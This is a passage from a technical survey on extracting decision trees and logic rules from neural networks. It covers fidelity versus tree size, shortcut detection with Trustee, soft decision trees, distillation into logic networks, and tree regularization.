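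The guaranteed method is efficient only when the numbers of towns and rounds are fixed and the tree is shallow. Its running-time bound includes the factor 2^(nlr), for n towns, l rounds and a tree of depth r. With six towns, six rounds and depth two, that factor alone is about 5 × 10²¹, so Le and Weber used a faster approximate version in their experiments.

The original networks were 100% accurate with update trees of depth two and depth three. The extracted models were about 90% accurate at depth three but only 74% to 76% accurate at depth two, even when the search tested every possible combination. The linear probes for the true paths, which Le and Weber trained to minimise squared error, also performed poorly. Their average test error was 0.21 at depth two and 0.33 at depth three, whereas always guessing one half would give 0.25. These networks may therefore have largely lacked the required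 linear representation, although the shortcuts in the second phase could also have lowered the accuracy.

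## How much fidelity does a small tree give?

An exact tree can have millions of nodes, so a user who wants something readable has to pick a size and accept some disagreement with the network. The amount of disagreement depends on the shape of the network's decision boundary, where the inputs lie, and the kinds of tests allowed at the tree's nodes.

### The cost of a diagonal boundary

Suppose a lender's network approves an applicant whenever income, x2, is greater than debts, x1. Both run from 0 to 1, and applicants are spread evenly over the resulting square. The network's decision boundary is the diagonal x1 = x2. A tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate that diagonal with a staircase.

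One way to build the staircase is to cut the square into k equal-width columns and give each column a single income threshold, set where the diagonal crosses the middle of the column. The tree finds the applicant's column, then compares income with that column's threshold. It has two leaves per column, or 2k in total.

In each column, the tree and the network disagree in two small triangles between the step and the diagonal. Each triangle is 1/(2k) wide and 1/(2k) high, so its area is 1/(8k²). With 2k triangles, the total disagreement is

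2k × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k).

Five columns therefore give 95% fidelity with 10 leaves, and 25 columns give 99% with 50 leaves. Reaching 99.9% takes 500 leaves.

More features make this much worse. Suppose the network approves applicants whose income exceeds the average of several other features. The same construction cuts each of the other features into k intervals and sets one threshold on income in every resulting box. With d features in total, that takes 2k^(d−1) leaves. Deviations partly cancel in an average, so fewer intervals per feature are enough, but the number of boxes still grows quickly:

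| Features | Leaves for 95% fidelity | Leaves for 99% fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 50 |
| 3 | 32 | 578 |
| 4 | 54 | 5,488 |
| 5 | 162 | 41,472 |

Fidelity can be higher on real data. The five-column tree and the network give different decisions only for applicants whose income and debts differ by less than 0.1. If a lender has no such applicants, the tree's ten leaves reproduce all of the network's decisions. Other trees may also need fewer leaves than a regular grid.

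A network's decision boundary can also be harder for a tree to copy than a straight diagonal. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) fits small models to a network's outputs around individual inputs. The fidelity of ordinary trees levelled off or fell once the network had more than two or three layers, while trees that split gradually instead of at a sharp threshold matched the deeper networks better.

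An oblique question removes the staircase. "Is income minus debts above zero?" matches the network exactly with two leaves, and one such question is enough however many features the average includes. M-of-N questions save leaves in the same way when the features are yes-or-no facts. An ordinary tree needs 462 leaves to decide whether at least 5 of 10 conditions hold, while a tree with M-of-N questions needs two. These questions are harder to understand, because the reader has to weigh or count up to ten things at once. Towell and Shavlik acknowledge that single rules from their MofN method are often harder to understand than single rules from SUBSET, although MofN's much shorter rule sets are usually easier as a whole.

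### Keeping the busiest branches

Trustee, a program that Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built for checking models that classify internet traffic, grows a large tree first and cuts it down afterwards. It needs only a model's answers and a data set, normally the training data. With the settings they suggest as a starting point, it works like this:

1. It labels the data with the model's answers, draws 30% of the cases at random and trains a CART tree on part of the draw.
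2. It tests the tree on the rest of the draw and adds another copy of each case on which tree and model disagree, so that later draws contain more of them.
3. After 50 rounds, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity.
4. It prunes that tree to the ten branches that handle the most cases.
5. It repeats all of this ten times and returns the tree whose decisions agree best, on average, with those of the other nine.

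The last step guards against an unlucky draw. When Jacobs and colleagues ran only the other steps 50 times on one problem, most trees agreed well with the others, but a few agreed on only about 80% of cases.

For the same problem, they plotted fidelity against the number of branches for four ways of limiting a tree. The curves were similar for all of them except capping the depth. Above a fidelity of about 0.9, the two methods that prune a full-grown tree did slightly better than capping the number of leaves. The main advantage of Trustee's pruning is therefore that the user directly chooses how many branches to read.

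Pruning sometimes reduces fidelity only slightly. For Kitsune, a system of small neural networks that gives network traffic an anomaly score, the full tree had an R² of 0.99 and its three most-used branches alone had an R² of 0.94, where 1 means that the tree reproduces the scores exactly. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues likewise found that ECLAIRE could drop the least reliable quarter of its intermediate rules with little loss.

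### A perfect score and a wrong prediction

Jacobs and colleagues used Trustee on seven published models, and the extracted trees had fidelity scores of 0.99 or 1.00. The perfect score was for a tree extracted from a convolutional network that distinguishes virtual private network (VPN) traffic from other traffic, using the first 784 bytes of each recording. The tree had three questions and gave the same answer as the network on every test case.

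The three questions concerned bytes 43, 47 and 49, which had nothing to do with VPNs. About 90% of the VPN recordings lacked a header that all the other recordings had, so their later bytes appeared at earlier positions. Byte 49 held a protocol number in most VPN recordings and part of a machine's hardware address in the others. The network had learned a shortcut, a pattern that separates the classes only because of how the data were collected.

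Jacobs and colleagues then tested the tree by changing those three bytes in the VPN recordings to resemble the other class. If the tree matched the network, the network would now misclassify every VPN recording, but its F1 score stayed at 0.955. The score fell only when they altered more bytes, to 0.856 for bytes 32 to 63, 0.734 for the first 64 bytes, and 0.398 for the first 128.

The network evidently had many redundant clues, and the tree needed only three of them. Because the clues occur together in the test data, a tree that uses any few of them can match the network perfectly there. The tree helped the researchers find the faulty headers, but it was wrong about what the network would do when the clues no longer occurred together. Measuring fidelity on ordinary test cases could not have revealed this error.

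Two of the other trees led to similar discoveries. For a random forest that detects attacks, Trustee's full tree had 899 nodes, but its top question was enough to identify every Heartbleed attack, using the size of the server's largest reply. The time between replies worked almost as well, because the attacker in the data never closed the connection. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that did close it, and the forest missed all of them. The tree for another intrusion detector, nPrintML, relied on a packet field that revealed which machines had produced the attacks. That detector's F1 score was 0.999 on its own data but averaged 0.282 on traffic from a university campus.

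A small tree does not need to be very faithful overall to expose a shortcut. One branch that handles most of a class can reveal it even if the rest of the tree is poor. But Jacobs and colleagues stress that finding no shortcut in the branches that handle the most inputs does not make a model trustworthy.

### After Trustee

In January 2025, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues extended the search for shortcuts in *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, which covers nine models from eight papers, including two of the large pretrained models that had recently appeared in networking. They judged none of the models credible and traced every failure to the training data. They had looked informally for reproducible papers with near-perfect scores, so the result does not show how common such failures are. They also concede that a tree cannot adequately imitate every model. Some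 of the same researchers have since studied pretrained network models through their hidden representations rather than trees, in *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues, 2025).

A tree can show which features a model seems to use, but an expert still has to decide which of them are shortcuts. *ShortcutCatcher* (Zhao, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) automates that decision with a second data set collected under different conditions. It ranks the model's most important features, retrains the model without each of them in turn, and discards the one whose removal most improves accuracy on the second data set. It then repeats this with the remaining features. Accuracy under new conditions rose as much as threefold. The method needs a suitable second data set, which many developers lack.

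*IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids the fidelity problem by using the rules themselves as the detector. The paper reports that even rule extractors designed for security disagree with their detectors on up to 7.17% of traffic flows. In IDSForge, a neural network learns ranges of normal values for each server, and a compiler turns these into rules that run without the network, so the explanation always matches the decision. The detector is still large, with 15,850 rules for the CIC-IDS2017 data set. An operator can read the rule behind an alert but could hardly review them all. CIC-IDS2017 is also the source of the Heartbleed and nPrintML shortcuts, so high accuracy on it is weak evidence of success elsewhere.

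### What an average can hide

When one answer is much more common than the other, a model can score well by always giving the common answer, whatever the input. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had one such task, MB-HIST, which uses the activity of about 1,000 genes to distinguish two types of breast tumour. One type makes up 91.3% of the cases. ECLAIRE's rules were right on 88.9% and the network itself on 91.2%, so neither did better than always naming the common type.

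The fidelity of ECLAIRE's rules was 89.4%, but we can't tell from the published figures whether they beat a constant answer. Judging from the accuracies, a constant answer would have agreed with the network on somewhere between 82.5% and 99.9% of cases. The rules had still learned something, because they beat a constant answer on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random case of one class above a random case of the other. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report an AUC of 77.4% for the rules and 88.4% for the network, while a constant answer gets 50%.

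Averages also hide what happens when the network is wrong. Towell and Shavlik measured this separately on their training examples:

| | Agreement overall | When the network was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters, MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Promoters, SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Splice junctions, MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Splice junctions, SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |

The first row cannot be exact, since an overall rate can't be higher than both of its parts. Rounding or separate averaging probably explains the discrepancy. The networks made few errors on these examples, so the last column is based on little data. Still, the gap is very large, and the method with the higher overall fidelity reproduced fewer of the errors on both problems.

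The promoter task has only two possible answers, so when the rules disagree with a wrong network, they are right. MofN's rules corrected about nine in ten of the network's mistakes, so an auditor relying on the rules would miss nearly all of them. This can happen even at very high fidelity. If a network is wrong on 2% of cases, a tree can agree with it on the other 98% and repeat none of its errors.

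### What did the network add?

A tree trained on the true answers will also agree with a good network on most cases, because both learn the easy ones. A fidelity of 94% is unimpressive if a directly trained tree of the same size reaches 93%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained C5.0 both ways but give no fidelity for the direct version. Their results do show how the two compare in accuracy:

| | True answers: accuracy | Rules | Network's answers: accuracy | Rules |
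|---|---|---|---|---|
| MB-ER | 91.1% | 18 | 92.7% | 22 |
| MB-HIST | 89.7% | 8 | 87.9% | 13 |
| MAGIC | 81.6% | 33 | 82.8% | 58 |
| MiniBooNE | 91.7% | 114 | 91.5% | 151 |
| Letters | 63.1% | 469 | 60.8% | 468 |

Learning from the network helped on two tasks and hurt on three. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between divisions of the data, and the rule sets were the same size only on letters. These results are not evidence that the network's labels help in general. TREPAN beat a directly trained tree on all four problems it was tested on, but it also had extra queries and M-of-N questions.

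A tree with high fidelity can even lose everything the network added, if its few disagreements all fall on cases the network got right. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear model used in place of a tree scored 0.919 for agreement with a network on medical insurance costs, but did worse at predicting the actual costs.

### Choosing and reporting a size

A sensible choice starts from the whole curve, with fidelity at each of a range of sizes on cases that played no part in growing the trees. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses the choice as minimising a sum of two terms, one for unfaithfulness and one for complexity. In the case of a tree, that could be

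disagreement + λ × number of leaves,

where λ is the disagreement a reader would accept to be rid of one leaf. For the lender's staircase, this is 1/(4k) + 2λk, which is smallest when k is about 1/√(8λ). If a leaf is worth a tenth of a percentage point, the best choice is 11 columns, which means 22 leaves and a fidelity of 97.7%. The formula makes the trade explicit but can't supply λ. That depends on what readers can follow, which only tests with people can settle.

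A disappointing curve may be due to the tree learner, because CART and C5.0 choose one question at a time and can miss the best tree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* points out that solvers that search for the best tree of a given size can work on the network's answers as well as on true labels. If the problem is small enough for such a solver, a lender could check whether a better ten-leaf tree exists before settling for fifty leaves.

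After choosing a size, the lender should compare the tree's fidelity with that of a constant answer and of a directly trained tree with the same number of leaves. It should then measure agreement separately for approvals, refusals and loans the network got wrong, using cases that played no part in choosing the size. The VPN example suggests also changing the features the tree relies on in some real applications and checking whether the network's decisions change as the tree predicts.

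Fidelity can also differ greatly between leaves, and *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying trees and their explanations, reports it for each leaf separately. The lender's ten-leaf staircase has an overall fidelity of 95%, but this ranges from 97% in the largest leaves to 75% in the smallest. In one of the smallest leaves, the tree refuses everyone with debts below 0.2 and income below 0.1, but the network approves a quarter of them.

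## What do soft decision trees gain, and can people read them?

CART and C4.5 choose a tree's questions one at a time, whereas neural networks are trained by gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights together in small steps. Gradient descent does not work on an ordinary tree. If an income threshold moves from 30,000 to 30,001, usually no applicant changes branch, so the error stays the same and there is no way to tell which direction is better. A soft decision tree replaces each sharp threshold with a probability that changes smoothly, so gradient descent can adjust all the questions at once.

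### How a soft tree works

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, train such a tree to stand in for a network. Each inner node computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and sends the case to the right with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(w·x + b))),

where w holds the node's weights, b is its bias, and a larger β makes the choice sharper. The left branch gets 1 − p. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every possible answer, which training also adjusts. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path.

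Suppose a lender's soft tree has two levels of questions and β is 1. The root computes 4 × steady income − 2. The right node computes 4 × home + 4 × clean record − 4 × large debts − 2, and the left node uses the same weights with a bias of −6. An applicant with a steady income, a home, a clean record and large debts gets totals of 2 at the root, 2 at the right node and −2 at the left node, so the probabilities of going right are 0.881, 0.881 and 0.119. The last column of the table shows how much each leaf adds to the training loss if the correct answer is "approve".

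| Path | Probability of the path | Leaf's probability of approval | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | 0.776 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| right, left | 0.105 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| left, right | 0.014 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| left, left | 0.105 | 0.02 | 0.41 |

Averaging the leaves' predictions, weighted by their path probabilities, gives a 75% probability of approval, while using only the most probable leaf gives 95%.

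The loss for one case is

L = −Σ P(leaf) × Σ T(answer) × log Q(answer),

where the first sum runs over the leaves and the second over the possible answers. P is the path probability, T the target and Q the leaf's probability for that answer. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra logarithm around the whole sum, which would make it undefined, but the accompanying text describes this version.) In the example the loss is 0.71, and 0.65 of it comes from the two leaves that are most opposed to approval, although the applicant has only a 21% chance of reaching them. Training therefore sharpens the choices that lead away from those leaves.

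A node can also get stuck sending nearly every case the same way. The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so later corrections are some 25 times smaller. Frosst and Hinton add a penalty at each node to prevent this:

−λ × (½ log α + ½ log(1 − α)).

Here α is the average probability of going right, weighting each case by its chance of reaching the node. If λ is 1, the penalty is 0.69 for an even split, 1.20 for a 90/10 split and 2.31 for a 99/1 split. λ halves at each level down the tree, because a node near the bottom may have only two digits left to separate, and one of them may be much more common than the other.

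### Learning from probabilities instead of labels

A tree can learn more from a network's output than from a label, because the output also shows which other answers were plausible. Suppose a network gives an untidy handwritten 3 a 90% probability of being a 3 and a 10% probability of being an 8. Two of the tree's leaves both give 3 a probability of 4%, but one gives 95% to 8 and the other gives 95% to 1. The loss against the label is 3.2 at either leaf, but the loss against the network's output is 2.9 at the leaf for 8 and 3.4 at the leaf for 1. Training on the output therefore moves 3s like this one towards the part of the tree that deals with 8s.

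Frosst and Hinton used a mixture of the labels and the network's probabilities as targets. Test accuracy rose on all three of their problems:

| | Depth of tree | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect4 positions | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | – |
| Letters | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

Distillation closed about half of the gap between the tree and the network on MNIST, but only about a sixth on letters, where the teacher was a group of networks. On the board game Connect4, an earlier method for training a whole tree by gradient descent had reached 76.5% at depth 8 and 77.45% at depth 20.

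These figures are accuracies. Frosst and Hinton do not report fidelity, but the error rates on MNIST give a range for it. The tree was wrong on 3.24% of the test images and the network on 0.79%, so they disagreed on between 2.45% and 4.03% of the images. The tree's fidelity was therefore between 96.0% and 97.6%.

### Trees with networks inside

Soft trees are older than deep learning. *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1993) puts small linear models, called experts, at the leaves of a tree, and "gating" nodes above them set how much each expert contributes. Because the boundaries between regions are soft, cases just outside a region also influence its expert, which makes the expert less dependent on chance patterns in a few examples. Frosst and Hinton simplified the experts to fixed distributions, which they call "bigots" because each one produces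 the same output for every input.

Later researchers made the trees more accurate by adding networks. In *Deep Neural Decision Forests*, Kontschieder, Fiterau and colleagues (2015) attach each node to an output unit of a deep image-recognition network and train the network and trees together. On MNIST, replacing the network's usual output layer with ten trees cut the error from 0.9% to 0.7%. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using forests for the network's three output layers cut the error from 10.02% to 7.84%. An ImageNet photograph counted as an error if its correct category was not among the model's five best guesses.

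Each node now tests whether a unit at the end of a deep network is active, but the tree doesn't describe what that unit responds to. *Visualizing the decision-making process in deep neural decision forest* (2019) therefore adds a map for each node showing which pixels most affect its routing probability.

In *Adaptive Neural Trees*, Tanno, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2018) place small neural networks throughout a decision tree to choose the branch at each node and transform the image on its way to the next one. The tree starts as a single leaf. At each leaf, the algorithm tries either splitting the data or adding another transforming layer. It keeps whichever change most improves the results on validation data, or neither if neither helps. A final round of training adjusts all the parts together.

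Tanno and colleagues then removed parts of the model to see which mattered. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their best single tree trained from scratch had an error of 8.31%. Growing it without branching raised the error to 9.29%, while growing it without the transforming layers raised it to 39.29%. The accuracy therefore depends far more on the transforming layers, which the tree structure does not explain, than on the branching. One tree separated natural from man-made objects, but Tanno and colleagues warn that a hierarchy that suits the task need not match human intuition.

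### What a reader sees at a node

Frosst and Hinton's own trees have no hidden layers, so every node tests the original input directly. For an image, each node's weights form a picture of the same size, called a filter. In an MNIST tree of depth 4, one filter separates 3s from 8s by checking the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. The root filter of the Connect4 tree separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre. Both are useful explanations, but Frosst and Hinton chose them as illustrations and did not test whether readers could follow the trees.

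The more accurate MNIST tree is also much larger than the one in the illustration. A full tree of depth 8 has 255 filters with 784 weights each, or about 200,000 weights. Explaining a single decision takes eight filters, or 6,272 weights. Filters are even harder to read when the data are not images, because the reader has only a list of numbers. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) cites the view that people struggle with explanations with more than three dimensions at once.

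Even for images, how clear a filter looks depends partly on how the researchers trained the tree. Hehn, Kooij and Hamprecht (2019), in *End-to-End Learning of Decision Trees and Forests*, found that the filters in their trees looked like noise until they added a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels. With the penalty, the outlines of digits, trousers and dresses appeared, and accuracy did not fall. Equally accurate trees can therefore have filters that look quite different. Hehn and colleagues also picked filters with interesting structures for their illustrations, and they could not identify the garment in one filter that separates coats from shirts and pullovers.

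### Following a single path

Averaging all the leaves makes an explanation far longer, because every filter in the tree then contributes to the answer. Frosst and Hinton therefore use only the most probable leaf, and report that averaging is only marginally more accurate. Tanno and colleagues also found little difference for their full model. Following one path raised its error on images by at most 0.06 percentage points, because most routing probabilities were already close to 0 or 1. When they removed the transforming layers, following one path raised the error by 1.0 to 1.4 points in five of six versions and lowered it by 1.0 in the other.

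A single path can still be a poor summary of what the tree computes. If the more likely branch has a probability of 0.9 at each of eight nodes, a case reaches the leaf at the end of that path with a probability of only 0.43. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) describes two ways to choose the path, by finding the most probable leaf or by taking the more probable branch at each node. These can lead to different leaves. Suppose the root sends a case right with probability 0.6, the right-hand node splits evenly, and the left-hand node sends cases to one of its leaves with probability 0.9. Going branch by branch leads to a leaf on the right with probability 0.30, but the most probable leaf is on the left, at 0.36. An explanation based on that leaf would have to include the less likely branch at the root.

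Making the tree hard removes the ambiguity. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) calls this "freezing". Dividing each node's total by a small number such as 0.01 pushes nearly every probability to 0 or 1, and an oblique tree with the same nodes can then replace the soft one. But the division also makes each node's function so steep that it is almost a sharp threshold, which causes numerical problems for gradient descent.

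Hehn and colleagues get around this by gradually making the choices steeper during training. They compared forests trained this way with forests whose steepness stayed fixed, and both kinds used hard choices for their final predictions. After the longest training, raising the steepness improved accuracy from 84.7% to 95.5% on letters and from 94.1% to 96.7% on handwritten postal digits, but lowered it from 98.1% to 97.4% on MNIST. The accuracy lost by switching to hard choices therefore depends heavily on whether the tree was trained for the switch.

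### Simpler questions

A hard tree can still have a long weighted sum at every node. The simplest fix is to keep only the feature with the largest weight, but this can change many decisions. For example, the right-hand node in the lender's soft tree is more likely to send a case right than left when at least two of three conditions hold (a home, a clean record, no large debts). Testing only "Owns a home?" gives the node's more likely direction for just six of the eight combinations of these conditions.

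A sparsity penalty instead shrinks the less useful weights during training, so the other weights can adjust. Marton describes a 2020 method by Blanquero and colleagues that penalises the number of features used at each node and in the whole tree, and reports that it produced much sparser trees without a substantial loss of accuracy. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) rewards nodes for concentrating their weight on a few features. Each node's test may then be easier to read, but the routing stays soft, so a reader still has many paths to consider.

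Marton goes further and trains hard trees with one feature per question from the start. The method makes hard choices when it computes an answer, but uses a straight-through operator, which calculates the weight adjustments as if the choices were smooth. Marton reports state-of-the-art results for interpretable trees on small tables of data. Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, argue that the mismatch between the two calculations substantially harms accuracy. They avoid it by expressing a hard tree exactly with ReLU units, so that ordinary gradient descent can train it, but the tree's questions are oblique. Both methods learn from data instead of from an existing network.

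### Distilling into logic gates

A differentiable logic network drops the tree structure but keeps the simple tests, with a first layer that compares single features with thresholds. The next layers combine the yes-or-no results in pairs, using operations such as AND and OR, and the last layer counts how many of the resulting rules support each answer. During training, each unit uses a weighted mixture of several operations and connections, and afterwards it keeps only those with the largest weights. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (2025) describes a further step, in which algebra software simplifies the finished rules.

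Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, trained such networks to imitate ordinary ones on 20 tables of data. Their loss is

α × T² × (distance from the teacher's probabilities) + (1 − α) × (error on the labels).

Here α sets the balance between the two goals, and T is a temperature that makes the teacher's less likely answers more visible. With scores of 4 and 0, for example, the teacher's probabilities are 98% and 2% at a temperature of 1, but 73% and 27% at a temperature of 4. Suh and Jha tried four variants, which differ in how they choose the settings and in which stages of training use the teacher. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight:

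| | Teacher | Logic network trained on labels | Best distilled logic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 79.3% | 59.4% | 74.9% |
| Heart | 83.8% | 79.7% | 86.6% |
| Letters | 97.0% | 72.6% | 75.5% |
| Stroke | 94.9% | 77.3% | 75.4% |

The best result on each data set makes distillation look more reliable than it was, because the best variant changes from one data set to the next. Averaged over all 20 data sets, the four variants' accuracy ranges from 0.6 points below that of the logic networks trained on labels to 0.9 points above it. Without the liver data, the 0.9-point gain falls to less than 0.2. The teachers were on average 8.6 points more accurate than the logic networks trained on labels, so most of that gap remains after distillation.

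But the distilled models can be very small. One for diabetes needs only nine operations, compared with 83 for the version trained on labels, and is slightly more accurate (85.8% against 84.3%). The teacher needs about 15,600 operations and reaches 94.9%. Suh and Jha do not report how often any of these models agree with their teachers, so the small diabetes model may be a readable classifier that doesn't describe the larger network well.

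Suh and Jha also trace one patient's diagnosis through a model for hepatitis C. The rules for "disease" get eight votes and those for "healthy" get seven. They explain the result by a high level of one liver enzyme, alkaline phosphatase, and low levels of two others. A doctor can read these conditions and question them, since liver damage usually raises the other two enzymes. But the explanation covers only the votes for "disease", and with a margin of one vote, a reader would also need to know what the seven votes for "healthy" were based on.

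## Can a network be trained so that a small tree fits it?

Ordinary training does not favour networks that a small tree can describe. Two networks can be about equally accurate even though one needs a much larger tree, so a developer who controls training can try to steer it towards the one with the smaller tree. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) does this with tree regularization, which penalises a network during training if the tree that imitates it tests too many conditions.

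### A penalty on path length

The usual penalties act on the weights. An L1 penalty adds up their absolute values and an L2 penalty adds up their squares. Both tend to simplify a network, but one with small weights may still need a large tree. Tree regularization minimises

prediction error + λ × average path length,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average path length is the mean number of questions a tree asks before it answers. The tree in question is one fitted to the network's current answers on the training examples.

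The lender's six-question tree refuses an applicant without a steady income after one question. The others face three or four questions, or 3.5 on average if every combination of home, record and debts is equally common. If half of all applicants have a steady income, the average path length is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 2.25. If 80% do, it is 3.0. Wu and colleagues prefer this measure to counting nodes because it is the number of steps a person takes to work out a typical answer. A node count would also penalise a long branch that only a few unusual cases need.

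Gradient descent cannot use this penalty directly, because a tiny change to one weight, like a tiny change to a tree's threshold, usually alters no answers. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second network, the surrogate, to estimate the path length from the main network's weights. The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so it has a gradient. Training alternates between the two networks:

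1. Train the main network for a while and save its weights along the way.
2. For each saved set of weights, fit a tree to the network's answers, prune it and measure its average path length.
3. Train the surrogate to predict these path lengths from the weights.
4. Continue training the main network, with the surrogate's estimate as the penalty.
5. Repeat from step 2 at regular intervals, using only recent weights, because older ones reveal little about the current network.

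Early on there are few saved weights, so Wu and colleagues add random ones and some from separate training runs without the penalty.

### Results on patients and speech

The method was tested on recurrent networks with up to 100 hidden units. In an artificial task, the correct answer was "yes" only when a hidden process was in a certain state and one of 14 features was on. With a strong penalty, the tree shrank to three questions that matched this rule.

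The real data came from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, 53,236 patients with HIV, and 630 people recorded reading aloud. The networks predicted outcomes such as the need for a ventilator or a dangerously low count of immune cells, and identified consonants such as "b" and "g" in the recordings. At short path lengths, tree regularization gave an AUC 5 to 10 percentage points higher than L1 or L2 penalties on sepsis and speech, and 3 to 15 points higher on the immune-cell count.

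The next table compares the penalised networks with trees trained directly on the data. The path lengths for the medical data are totals over separate trees for the different outcomes.

| | Direct tree: path length | AUC | Network, lighter penalty: path length | AUC | Network, heavier penalty: path length | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial task | 29.4 | 92.1% | 28.2 | 94.2% | 9.1 | 90.6% |
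| Ventilator (sepsis) | 76.2 | 85.1% | 73.8 | 87.6% | 26.1 | 67.5% |
| Immune cells (HIV) | 62.2 | 59.4% | 54.1 | 72.6% | 23.9 | 61.4% |
| Speech | 59.2 | 86.7% | 58.4 | 93.1% | 28.4 | 90.0% |

With the lighter penalty, the networks did better than direct trees of similar or greater path length. The heavier penalty worked well on speech but made the ventilator predictions much worse. Logistic regression reached 82.4% on the ventilator task with a total path length of 32.5.

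The AUC in the network columns is for the network, not the tree fitted to it, so the comparison unfairly favors the method. Wu and colleagues do not report how accurate the fitted trees are. The trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test examples, and agreement was lowest for deaths in hospital. A doctor who follows the tree gets the tree's accuracy, which may be no better than that of a tree trained directly.

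At moderate path lengths, using a smaller network worked at least as well as the penalty on two of the tasks. On the speech task, an unpenalised network with five hidden units had a path length of 49.3 and an AUC of 94.5%, while a penalised one with 75 units had a path length of 46.7 and an AUC of 92.9%. On the ventilator task, an unpenalised network with five units had 45.4 and 88.0%, compared with 48.2 and 83.4% for a penalised one with 100 units. The penalty is more useful for reaching paths shorter than these.

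Wu and colleagues also tried a hybrid, in which a hidden Markov model (a simpler model that assigns each moment to one of a few states) makes the basic prediction and a penalised network corrects it. The hybrid reached an AUC of 88% for ventilators with a path length of 28, while the network alone needed 60. But the path length of 28 includes only the questions about the correction, and a reader also has to understand the Markov model.

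A sepsis specialist found the ventilator tree sensible because its questions were about breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital was odder, giving some young patients without organ failure a high risk of dying and some patients with organ failure a low one. This led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. On the artificial task, seven of ten runs with a strong penalty produced trees with the same structure, while trees from weakly penalised networks varied widely.

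### One tree for each kind of patient

Requiring one small tree to fit the whole network can be too restrictive. A strong penalty can replace a complicated but correct boundary with a single straight cut. It can also make the network's predictions trivial for one group of patients while leaving them complex for another. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore train the network so that a small tree fits it in each of several regions, such as surgical and non-surgical patients. Experts choose the regions beforehand, and a single network covers all of them.

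Adding up the regions' path lengths does not solve the problem. If two regions have path lengths of 1 and 6, giving everyone in the simple region the same answer lowers the sum by 1, as much as shortening the complex region's paths from 6 to 5, and may reduce accuracy less. Penalising only the region with the longest paths avoids this, but two regions can alternately grow more complex, and training took about nine times as long. The final version uses a function called sparsemax to spread the penalty over the few most complex regions. For path lengths of 5, 4.6 and 2, it gives weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

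In an artificial problem with five regions, the regional penalty gave an accuracy of 93.1% with an average path length of 8.2 within regions. The global penalty gave 84.5% and 6.3, and training without a penalty gave 83.0% and 17.9. The regional method had an advantage because it was given the regions. On four standard data sets, however, giving the globally penalised network each case's region did not help. The regions in those four tests were clusters found by an algorithm, although Wu and colleagues consider it essential that people understand the regions.

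The medical tests used more meaningful groups. The intensive-care data was grouped by three levels of organ failure or five types of care unit, and the HIV data by four ranges of immune-cell count. At short path lengths, the regional penalty gave more accurate networks than the global one, and the trees agreed with the networks on about 90% of cases. The drawback is that there are more trees to read, one for every outcome in every region.

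Only two doctors gave opinions, one in intensive care and one in HIV. The intensive-care doctor found that the groups matched how he thought about patients, and asked whether oxygen could come higher in one tree. For a high-risk group, the HIV specialist preferred the tree from the network to one trained directly on that group, because the network's tree used more genetic information about the virus.

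In the 2019 work, Wu and colleagues also revised the earlier claim that training was robust. They found that the original surrogate was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that repeated runs often produced different results. Training the surrogate on mixtures of recent weights cut its average squared error from 0.069 to 0.015. Pruning the trees and removing randomness from the tree learner also helped.

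### Pruning connections and forcing units on or off

An older way to prepare a network is to remove connections with little influence before extracting rules. In the 1990s Setiono trained networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For each connection from an input to a hidden unit, he then multiplied its weight by the unit's weight to each output. If the largest product was below a threshold, he removed the connection and retrained the network, repeating this until the error became too high. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, he would remove a connection with weight 0.5 into a unit whose largest outgoing weight is 0.1, because the product is 0.05.

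*Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction* (González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz, 2017) adapted this to deep networks to help DeepRED. DeepRED had recovered the odd-number function from a network that Zilke built by hand. But when González and colleagues trained fully connected networks of the same shape on that function, rules extracted using some of the input combinations never classified more than half of the others correctly.

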